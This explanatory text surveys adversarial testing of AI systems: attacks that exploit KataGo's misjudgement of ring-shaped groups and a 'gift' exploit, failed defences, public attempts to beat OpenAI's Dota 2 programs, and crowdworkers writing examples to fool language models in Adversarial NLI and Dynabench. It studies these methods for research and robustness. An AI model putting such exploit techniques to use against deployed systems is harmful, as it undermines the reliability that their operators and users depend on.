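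Other researchers have tried to help people find these errors. Vandenhof and Law, in *Contradict the Machine*, summarised a model's confident predictions as simple rules, showed them to paid workers and challenged the workers to produce counterexamples. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave more of the search to an algorithm, which grouped unlabelled examples into clusters and chose which examples a person should label next, based on where errors had turned up so far. This reduces the labelling needed, but it can find only errors already in the pool, while a person who can search the whole web or write new examples can find others.

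### Why a collection of past attacks goes stale

Running a game like this once and using the results to test every later version would be convenient. Suppose players find 500 pages that fool version 1 of a classifier. Version 1 has a 100% error rate on these pages because the researchers kept only pages that fooled it. The developers then train version 2 on 400 of the pages and test it on the other 100, where its error rate is 4%.

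Some of that fall in the error rate would probably have happened without any real improvement. If the developers had retrained the classifier on a fresh sample of ordinary pages, it would have made its errors on slightly different pages, getting some of the 500 right by luck and making new mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the fall may be a real improvement on the kinds of page that the players found. In that case, 4% is a fair estimate of the error on further pages drawn in the same way, but people who write hate speech have no reason to keep to those kinds of page, and the improvement may not carry over to others. *Beat the Machine* describes two models trained on different groups' finds, and what each model learned was of little use on the other group's pages.

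Repeated use makes the collection even less informative. Developers who see the score after every change tend to keep the changes that improve it, even if they never train on the test pages. A public collection can also leak into training data, as benchmark questions do. Meanwhile, attackers drop the methods that no longer work. After a few years, a high score may show little more than that the developers have fixed the old problems. Defences that passed fixed tests like these have since failed against people who adapted their attacks to those defences.

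Old attacks are still worth running because an update can easily bring back a problem that the developers fixed a year earlier, and a failed test would reveal it. But passing these tests is only weak evidence that the system can resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Does the worst case matter if nobody is attacking?

Many systems have no opponents. Nobody gains much by fooling a program that sorts holiday photos, and its developers would be mostly right to decide that a failure on 1 photo in 100,000 is not worth their time. Work on rare failures takes effort away from common ones, and training heavily on extreme cases can make a model worse. Attenberg and colleagues concede that giving too much weight to a model's biggest mistakes "can be catastrophic for learning".

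It fails when there are very many inputs or when some errors cost far more than others. A filter that checks a billion pages will make 10,000 errors of a kind that affects 1 page in 100,000. Attenberg and colleagues add that a single page can do serious damage, for example to the reputation of a company whose advert appears next to hate speech. A simple average gives every error the same weight, but the developers can take costs into account. If w(k) is the share of pages that are of kind k, and c(k) is the cost of an error on one of them, then

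expected cost per page = Σk w(k) × e(k) × c(k)

Suppose ordinary errors affect 2% of pages and cost 1 cent each, while the system always fails on a rare kind of page that makes up one in 100,000, and each of those failures costs $1,000. The ordinary errors cost an average of $0.0002 per page and the rare failures cost $0.01, which is fifty times as much. Even with no attacker involved, the developers would do well to pay someone to look for the rare kind of page.

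Rare errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. For example, speakers with an uncommon speech disorder may be a tiny share of a speech recognition program's users, but the program may fail nearly every time they speak. Developers who look only at average performance may never notice, particularly if those users give up on the product without complaining.

Not every possible failure is worth finding. If an input would never occur without an opponent, its share w(k) is zero in ordinary use, and so is its expected harm. For example, the sensor on a shop's automatic door does not need to recognise customers who somersault. But if the shop connects the same sensor to its burglar alarm, a burglar has a reason to somersault past it, and the developers can no longer estimate w(k) from the behaviour of ordinary customers.

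## What have people found by playing to exploit game programs?

In 2022, researchers found a way to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in nearly every game. One of them then learned to do it by hand. Such a blind spot might seem surprising, especially in a program that can beat the best human players. Board game programs face an opponent in every game, so their developers, unlike the makers of a photo sorter, can't neglect the worst case.

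In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learns, and what it rarely sees

KataGo learns by self-play: it plays against itself and trains on the results. Its neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, has two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo refines these estimates by searching through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to bring the policy closer to the moves the search preferred, and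 the value closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a 19-day training run from scratch, on up to 28 graphics processors, that reached the strength of Facebook's ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Let x be a position where KataGo is to move and c a position one move later. V(c) is the average of the network's estimates over the positions examined so far from c onwards, P(c) is the policy's probability for the move that leads to c, and S counts the positions in the tree from a given point onwards. The search follows the move with the highest score:

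score(c) = V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly examined. The constant α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 1 and the tree contains 1,001 positions. Move A has V = 0.99, P = 0.80 and 900 positions, so its score is about 1.02. Move B has V = 0.95, P = 0.01 and 5 positions, so its score is about 1.00, and the search examines A again. If A actually loses a large group but the network fails to detect this, V stays near 0.99 until the search is deep enough to reach positions where the loss is obvious. KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

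Each step of this search is a *visit*, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much the program searches. With no search, it plays the policy's moves.

Self-play has the same weakness as the six days of recordings of walking Marines. Positions that neither copy of KataGo tends to create hardly appear in the training data, and no opponent exploits the program's mistakes in judging them. Simplified versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training on a game as large as Go stops far short of that. Training does tend to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because one copy eventually stumbles on them and the other learns to respond.

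### An adversary trained against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's remaining weaknesses by training a second program to beat it while KataGo's network stayed frozen. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. The threat model therefore let the attacker run a copy of KataGo on any position, but not see its weights.

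An adversary that trained only against the strongest KataGo would lose every game and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions, which the project publishes, and moved it on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. They then gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary built up one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, which led KataGo to pass. In Go, two passes in a row end the game, so the adversary passed too and won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% after its last move, while its real win rate was 1.2%.

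Some observers objected that a human might pass in the same position, because human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, which would make the result a quirk of the scoring rules. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules used in the match, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play. They also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

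The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different adversary. This one draws KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

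More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary had also learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins over KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins at a much lower setting. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to save each game. It chose a losing move in all five.

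Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days (roughly six years) on one V100, a chip common in data centres. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a later paper, some of the same researchers put it at 10%, because they used a higher estimate for KataGo's training. By either estimate, the attack took much less computing power than building a program as strong as KataGo, but more than most hobbyists have.

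### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

KataGo had a clear blind spot for ring-shaped groups of stones. In the games it lost this way, it usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested why the program misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel back to where they started, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and the group looks safer than it is.

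A more careful method would keep track of which liberties it had already counted, but that takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so the simple method would almost always give the right answer. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. It is supported by the fact that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded.

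### What it means that the adversary loses to beginners

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played the ring-building adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. In more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals.

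This shows that the adversary does not win by being a better Go player than KataGo. Its early moves are poor, and KataGo is soon far ahead. The adversary wins only because KataGo fails to protect one group of stones, which a person who had played for a few months might save.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the adversary, which predicted its human opponents' moves as if KataGo were playing them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary already did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

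The result also shows that a single rating is misleading. Ratings of Go players and programs predict winners well when both sides are trying to play good Go. KataGo's rating is an average over such opponents, so it did not predict how KataGo would do against an opponent that played badly almost everywhere and well in one kind of fight.

KataGo's network was frozen, while the adversary had millions of games to practise on it. A person who lost a huge group this way would probably be on guard in the next game. The match is therefore a poor test of who learns better, but the threat model is realistic because programs that people download and run are normally frozen too. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they did not test programs for other games.

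### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its game records well enough to use it himself. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, calls him an amateur player. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot built on KataGo by someone outside the team and then the strongest bot available to play on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. According to *Human games*, the project's page of game records, he had no computer help beyond his earlier study of the adversary. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

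Pelrine also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are placed on the board at the start. A top professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo itself and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each made 100,000 visits per move. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six games out of nine.

Fifteen games is a small sample. If they had been independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate would run from about 68% to almost 100%. Even a 68% win rate would be remarkable for an amateur against a bot that professionals could hardly ever beat.

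An automated search, not Pelrine, discovered the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a practice partner and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before the adversary did. These users mostly wanted to learn good moves, and they had little reason to build a strange and normally losing position on purpose.

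Pelrine used the strategy against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, because it had trained only against KataGo and kept playing as if its opponent would reply like KataGo. Pelrine understood the purpose of the strategy and could change the details when an opponent answered differently. The comparison is rough, because the adversary faced Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and Pelrine played most of his games against it at about a tenth of that. But other people also used the strategy successfully against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A person who has understood an attack on one program can try it on a program like FineArt, even though a search that needs a copy of its target can't attack such a program directly.

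After KataGo's developer started training it on rings, online Go players found other arrangements of stones in which it misjudged rings, and he added these to the training as well. The players already knew what kind of group to look for, which made their search much easier than the adversary's had been. Their work therefore falls somewhere between Pelrine's use of a known strategy and the discovery of an unknown one. It's not clear how many arrangements they found or how many hours they spent.

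### Three attempts to defend a Go program

A human beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack in one short lesson, so it seems reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program, a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

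The KataGo project had already begun the simplest defence, which was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions that contained a ring. These games made up 0.08% of the total from December 2022, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that made only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

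Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for much longer. New adversaries beat both with variants of the ring. The researchers also found an unrelated exploit, which they called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones where it would need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but the rule so rarely changes the result that KataGo had probably not learned when it matters.

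Their next defence was *iterated adversarial training*. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth version lost 59% of games to the final adversary at 4,096 visits, and it also lost to two new adversaries that had taken no part in the rounds.

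The third defence tested Wu's explanation that convolutional networks cause the problem by passing information only between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

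The table lists the main results. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of the adversary it started from, with the training of the program it attacked. Every adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing power as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
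| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | new ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
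| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | final adversary from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | new ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

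The 467% is high because the transformer had received little training, about 560 chip-days, while the original adversary alone had taken about 2,200. Adapting that adversary took about another 410 chip-days, still nearly three-quarters of the transformer's own training. This result is weaker for the attackers than the others in the table, but it shows that convolution can't be the whole cause. The other half of Wu's explanation, the rarity of rings in self-play, remains plausible. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

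The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The gift attack also became less effective as KataGo searched more. But the nine rounds seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended version from 2022 beat the nine-round program in 66% of games when both made 4,096 visits.

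The training probably fails because rings vary so much. They differ in size, the shape of the stones inside, the number of liberties each group has, and many combinations of these. A human recognizes the same problem each time and solves it the same way, by capturing the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but this carried over poorly to others, and an adversary needs only one kind of ring that still works. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so the defenders ran short of attacks to learn from. Developers who train language models on known jailbreaks face a similar difficulty.

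Pelrine also tried the new strategies, and the defences made it harder for him to win. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, records his games against the December 2023 network. He succeeded with the gift attack only when KataGo made a single visit per move, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He won with one variant of the ring at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts, and with the larger ring at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He had practised on the harder variant first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the harder game, he found that the last threat before the capture had to look like an ordinary, valuable move unrelated to the ring.

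One win in more than 20 attempts is a much lower attack success rate than 14 in 15, so the defended version would be much harder to exploit reliably by hand. But the defence would mostly just delay someone who needed only one win and could keep trying.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a comparable attack on KataGo's networks of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether the ring still works against them. By September 2026 the project had switched its strongest networks to transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but reports no test on rings. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design solved the problem. But the new networks are far better trained than that experimental program, and years of practice on rings may have helped.

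A match in 2026 shows how strong KataGo remains in ordinary play. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, won two of three games after receiving two handicap stones and extra thinking time. He apparently did not use the ring attack. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine stones. The versions and settings differed, but those differences alone can hardly explain such a wide gap. Unlike Shin, who was trying to play better Go than KataGo, Pelrine was trying to make the bot fail.

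### Dota 2: what the public found

In the Go experiments, an algorithm found the main weakness first. People had to find weaknesses themselves when OpenAI let the public play its programs for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five normally fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's programs also learned by self-play.

OpenAI's 2017 program played a restricted version of the game, with one player on each side, and beat leading professionals. OpenAI then invited visitors at the game's world championship to beat it by any means they liked. It doesn't seem to have published how many of the roughly one thousand games the program lost, but it described three approaches that won. In the first, the player lured away the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each side and led them around the map in a growing crowd until the program's undefended tower fell. In the second, the player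 bought items that made their character faster at the start, which allowed an early kill. The third took great skill and depended on landing several attacks in quick succession in the opening minutes. Like the ring in Go, the lure is something a sensible opponent would hardly ever try, and the program had probably met nothing like it in self-play.

OpenAI Five, the later program for full teams, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, again in a restricted version of the game. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. By OpenAI's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the program, which lost 42 games (0.6%) to 29 teams (0.9%).

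Only 29 teams shared the 42 wins, so 13 wins went to teams that had already won. If every team had the same small chance in every game, repeat wins would be very rare, because the average team played only two or three games. Some of these teams were probably much better than the rest, and some may have found a reusable strategy. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the program's 99.4% win rate is an average over the teams that happened to play, most of which had little time to learn how it played.

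## What is gained when people write test examples to fool a model?

KataGo's developer added the rings that online players discovered to the program's training. Language researchers have organised similar exchanges on a larger scale, mostly with paid writers. In *adversarial data collection*, people write examples to fool a model that answers them immediately, and researchers use the results to test models, train them, or both. Unlike the players of "Beat the Machine", who searched for existing web pages, these writers make up new text and can try anything they can put into words.

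Writing test examples to fool a model became popular around 2019, when models were reaching top scores on ordinary language tests within a year or two, partly by relying on shortcut features. The method produced much harder tests but has been less reliable for improving models.

### How the procedure works

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage shows that a sentence is definitely correct (entailment), shows that it is definitely incorrect (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

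A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk receives a passage and a label, and has to write a sentence that fits the label but that the model will label differently. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The worker had to contradict the passage and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this as entailment.

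If the model gives the right label, the worker sees the model's probability for each label and tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. After fooling the model, the worker explains what might have caused the error, and two other people check the worker's label. If they disagree, a third decides. For the melee sentence, one checker chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and the third agreed with the worker. Neutral was a reasonable choice, since the passage doesn't say that a melee weapon is useless at a distance, and some melee weapons, such as spears, can be thrown.

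These checks removed a large share of the apparent failures. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Writers who earn a bonus for every error have a reason to submit doubtful cases, and some of their labels were wrong.

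The researchers built the test set only from confirmed errors, but the training set also included attempts that the model had labelled correctly. They kept some workers' sentences out of training so that a model could not do well on them just by learning those workers' habits. Then they trained a new model on the enlarged training set and had the workers try to fool it in the next round.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

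In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT, a 2018 language model from Google trained on SNLI and MNLI, two older collections whose writers were not trying to fool a model. The second and third rounds used RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook. The researchers trained several copies of it from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides.

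Workers produced a confirmed model error in 18.3% of attempts in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third (6.9% on the third round's Wikipedia passages). Each confirmed error took them an average of 199 seconds in the first round and 355 in the second. The models were getting harder to fool, but part of the first drop in the error rate probably came from the change from BERT to RoBERTa rather than from the workers' examples.

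The table shows accuracy on each round's test set and on MNLI. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (opponent in round 1) | ordinary | 0% | 29% | 29% | 87% |
| RoBERTa (opponent in round 2) | ordinary + round 1 | 69% | 19% | 22% | 91% |
| RoBERTa (opponent in round 3) | ordinary + rounds 1 and 2 | 71% | 44% | 20% | 91% |
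| RoBERTa | ordinary + all three rounds | 74% | 49% | 44% | 91% |
| XLNet | ordinary + all three rounds | 68% | 51% | 48% | 90% |
| RoBERTa, without seeing the passage | ordinary + all three rounds | 50% | 46% | 43% | 60% |

BERT was bound to score zero on the first test set, which contains only its errors. Its 29% on the second round is more informative, because the workers in that round were trying to fool RoBERTa. BERT still did worse than guessing on their sentences, so they must have found weaknesses that the two models shared.

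Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the second test from 19% to 49% without lowering its MNLI score. But a RoBERTa that saw only the workers' sentences scored 46% (last row of the table), which makes the gain look less impressive. Nobody can do the task properly without reading the passage, so this model must have relied on patterns in how the workers wrote, such as using more negative words in contradictions. Nie and colleagues conclude that the later tests were so difficult that reading the passage hardly helped. Much of the improvement on those rounds may also have come from learning the workers' habits.

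The workers' examples did teach RoBERTa something more general. Trained only on the roughly 163,000 adversarial examples, it scored 86% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on 943,000 ordinary ones. Adding the adversarial examples to the ordinary data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, perhaps because the workers had often used numbers to fool the models. Its accuracy on a test of negation stayed almost the same.

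### "Beat the AI" and Dynabench

*Beat the AI* (2020), by Max Bartolo and colleagues, used the method for question answering. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer shared too few words with the worker's. They did this with three models of increasing strength. With the stronger models, workers took longer to produce each valid question, and people also did worse at answering the questions. Some of the added difficulty therefore affected people as well as models, and a question that people also find hard is less useful for exposing a model's blind spot.

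*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website. It began with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Visitors tried to fool a recent model, other people checked the results, and researchers could use the examples to build the next model. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for setting up new tasks on the site.

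Kiela and colleagues cared more about the worst case than the average for systems in critical settings, so they proposed judging a model by how often people manage to fool it. For the sentiment task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch while others edited a real product or service review until it fooled the model, and the edited reviews were more varied.

### A randomised test of adversarial training data

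Existing datasets make it hard to tell whether adversarial examples are better training data than ordinary ones, because different people wrote them about different passages. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Workers earned 75 cents for every five questions, and those with a model to fool earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

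The researchers then made training sets of equal size. Suppose two of the five questions that a worker wrote about a passage fooled BERT. The first set included those two, the second included two of the five chosen at random, and the third included two questions about the same passage from workers who had no model to fool. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

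The table shows BERT's scores after training on each set of about 11,300 questions. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over ten training runs. The adversarial test contains questions from *Beat the AI* that people wrote to fool RoBERTa.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | BioASQ (biomedicine) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
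| Fooled BERT | 11.0 | 23.5 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 12.4 | 30.3 | 51.9 | 24.7 |
| Written without a model | 9.1 | 35.1 | 56.4 | 28.6 |

Models did better on adversarial questions after training on other adversarial questions than after training on ordinary ones. The advantage was larger for RoBERTa, which scored 21.9 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 12.8 after training on ordinary questions. But Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 datasets from other sources, and BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six. The main exception was DROP, a test that involves counting and arithmetic, where training on adversarial questions often helped. DROP's makers had also accepted only questions that a model got wrong.

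On BioASQ, BERT lost about 5 points when it trained on questions that people had written to fool it, and about another 7 when the researchers kept only the questions that succeeded. The second loss is easier to understand with a formula. Let q(k) be the share of questions of kind k among everything people write, and e(k) the share of those that the model gets wrong. Then the share of kind k among the questions that fool the model is

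s(k) = q(k) × e(k) / Σj q(j) × e(j)

where the sum covers all kinds of question. Suppose 30% of questions ask about people or dates and the model gets 10% of these wrong, while it gets 40% of all other questions wrong. Then questions about people and dates make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or about 10%, of the selected set. A model that trains only on this set gets little practice at something it will often have to do.

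In the study's samples of 1,130 questions, "when" began 148 of the ordinary questions, 103 of those written to fool BERT, and 50 of those that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and that the workers noticed and stopped asking them. When the researchers added the new questions to 23,100 existing ordinary ones, adversarial training matched ordinary training on some of the other datasets but still did worse on many.

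### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. Running the procedure for years was impractical, so they shrank the task. Workers wrote sentences about just ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, and the model only had to decide whether each sentence followed from its paragraph. The researchers ran 20 rounds under each of three conditions, collecting 550 sentences per round in each condition. Workers had no model in the first condition, tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed in the second, and tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after each round in the third.

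Eight researchers wrote 1,000 test examples without using a model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. By the twentieth, the model from the retraining condition led with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%. Training on the sentences that workers wrote against the unchanging model also produced a more accurate model than training on ordinary sentences, though by a smaller margin.

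Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary sentences, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because the model trained on ordinary sentences soon stopped improving much. Retraining the model probably helped because workers no longer earned a bonus for tricks it had learned to handle. The sentences written against the retrained model became more complex from round to round, while the complexity of those in the other two conditions stayed about the same.

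The two studies tested different things, so this result need not contradict the randomised study. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on new subjects and new kinds of text. Wallace and colleagues tested theirs on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs, and by the end the models had seen about 700 examples for each paragraph. On MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on overlapping words, the final models from all three conditions scored about the same as the RoBERTa model they started from. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing covered a narrow domain more thoroughly than ordinary writing did, but neither study found a general improvement on unfamiliar text.

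Adversarial training often did harm in the randomised study but apparently did none in the longer one, perhaps because the models had different starting points. Wallace and colleagues added their sentences to a model that had already learned the task from three large collections, while the largest losses in the randomised study occurred in models that had learned question answering from the adversarial questions alone. Losses were smaller when Kaushik and colleagues mixed in ordinary questions, which fits this explanation. But the studies also used different tasks, and nobody seems to have run 20 rounds of question answering to check.

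### Is a test made from one model's errors fair?

Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both miss 40 of the same questions. They are equally accurate. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only the 100 questions that model A got wrong. On this new test, model A scores 0% and model B scores 60%. Model C got 200 of the original questions wrong, but only 30 of them are among the 100 that were kept. It scores 70% on the new test and beats model B, even though it made twice as many mistakes on the original one.

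Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests reward developers for making models that are different without being better. They also worry that the tests drift away from the skill they are meant to measure. In the formula above, if the model never fails on a kind of question, s(k) is zero and that kind disappears from the test, however important it is to the task. A later model could then lose the ability to answer those questions without losing points. Bowman and Dahl would rather make ordinary tests larger, harder and more carefully labelled.

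*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) looks for these effects in experiments. Most of its evidence is about automatic filtering, in which a program removes the questions that a chosen model answers easily from an existing test. The researchers did this with 18 models and four tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually dropped several places when the researchers filtered the test with a version of the same model. Human labellers had also agreed least on the questions that remained, so some may have had no clear answer.

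There is less evidence on examples that people write. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored well below chance while most other models scored close to it, which suggests that the test was harder for RoBERTa. But only two of the 18 models on Phang and colleagues' list served as opponents in the datasets they examined, and stronger models still tended to do better. They did not draw a firm conclusion. Bowman is an author of both papers, so the papers are not fully independent.

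To make a test less dependent on the peculiarities of one model, people can write examples against several models at once. Dynabench started a fourth round of Adversarial NLI with two models of different designs, partly for this reason. The test will still leave out any skill that both models have mastered.

Bowman and Dahl prefer to pair an ordinary test with a competition in which people try to fool each model separately and the organisers compare how hard each one was to fool. No model then has to answer questions chosen because another model failed them. Public contests to attack chatbots work in a broadly similar way. The comparison is fair only if equally capable people try equally hard to fool every model, and Nie and colleagues attach much the same condition to their error rates.

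How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If developers want to find and fix A's errors, a collection of those errors is what they need, and it doesn't matter that B would do better on it. The objection is serious when someone uses the collection to rank models, or quotes A's score as if it measured A's general ability.

### From BERT to Humanity's Last Exam

The models in these experiments and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2020, GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, did hardly better than guessing on Adversarial NLI when it had only a few examples to learn from. Kiela and colleagues cited this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. But Phang and colleagues found that by late 2021, the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, scored above chance on the second and third rounds without training on any of the adversarial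 examples. The sentences in those rounds had not changed, and they showed only what had fooled RoBERTa in 2019.

Nie and colleagues expected this and said that researchers could always collect another round. They can, but each round needs new writers, new checkers and access to the latest model. Without new rounds, the dataset becomes outdated like any other collection of past attacks.

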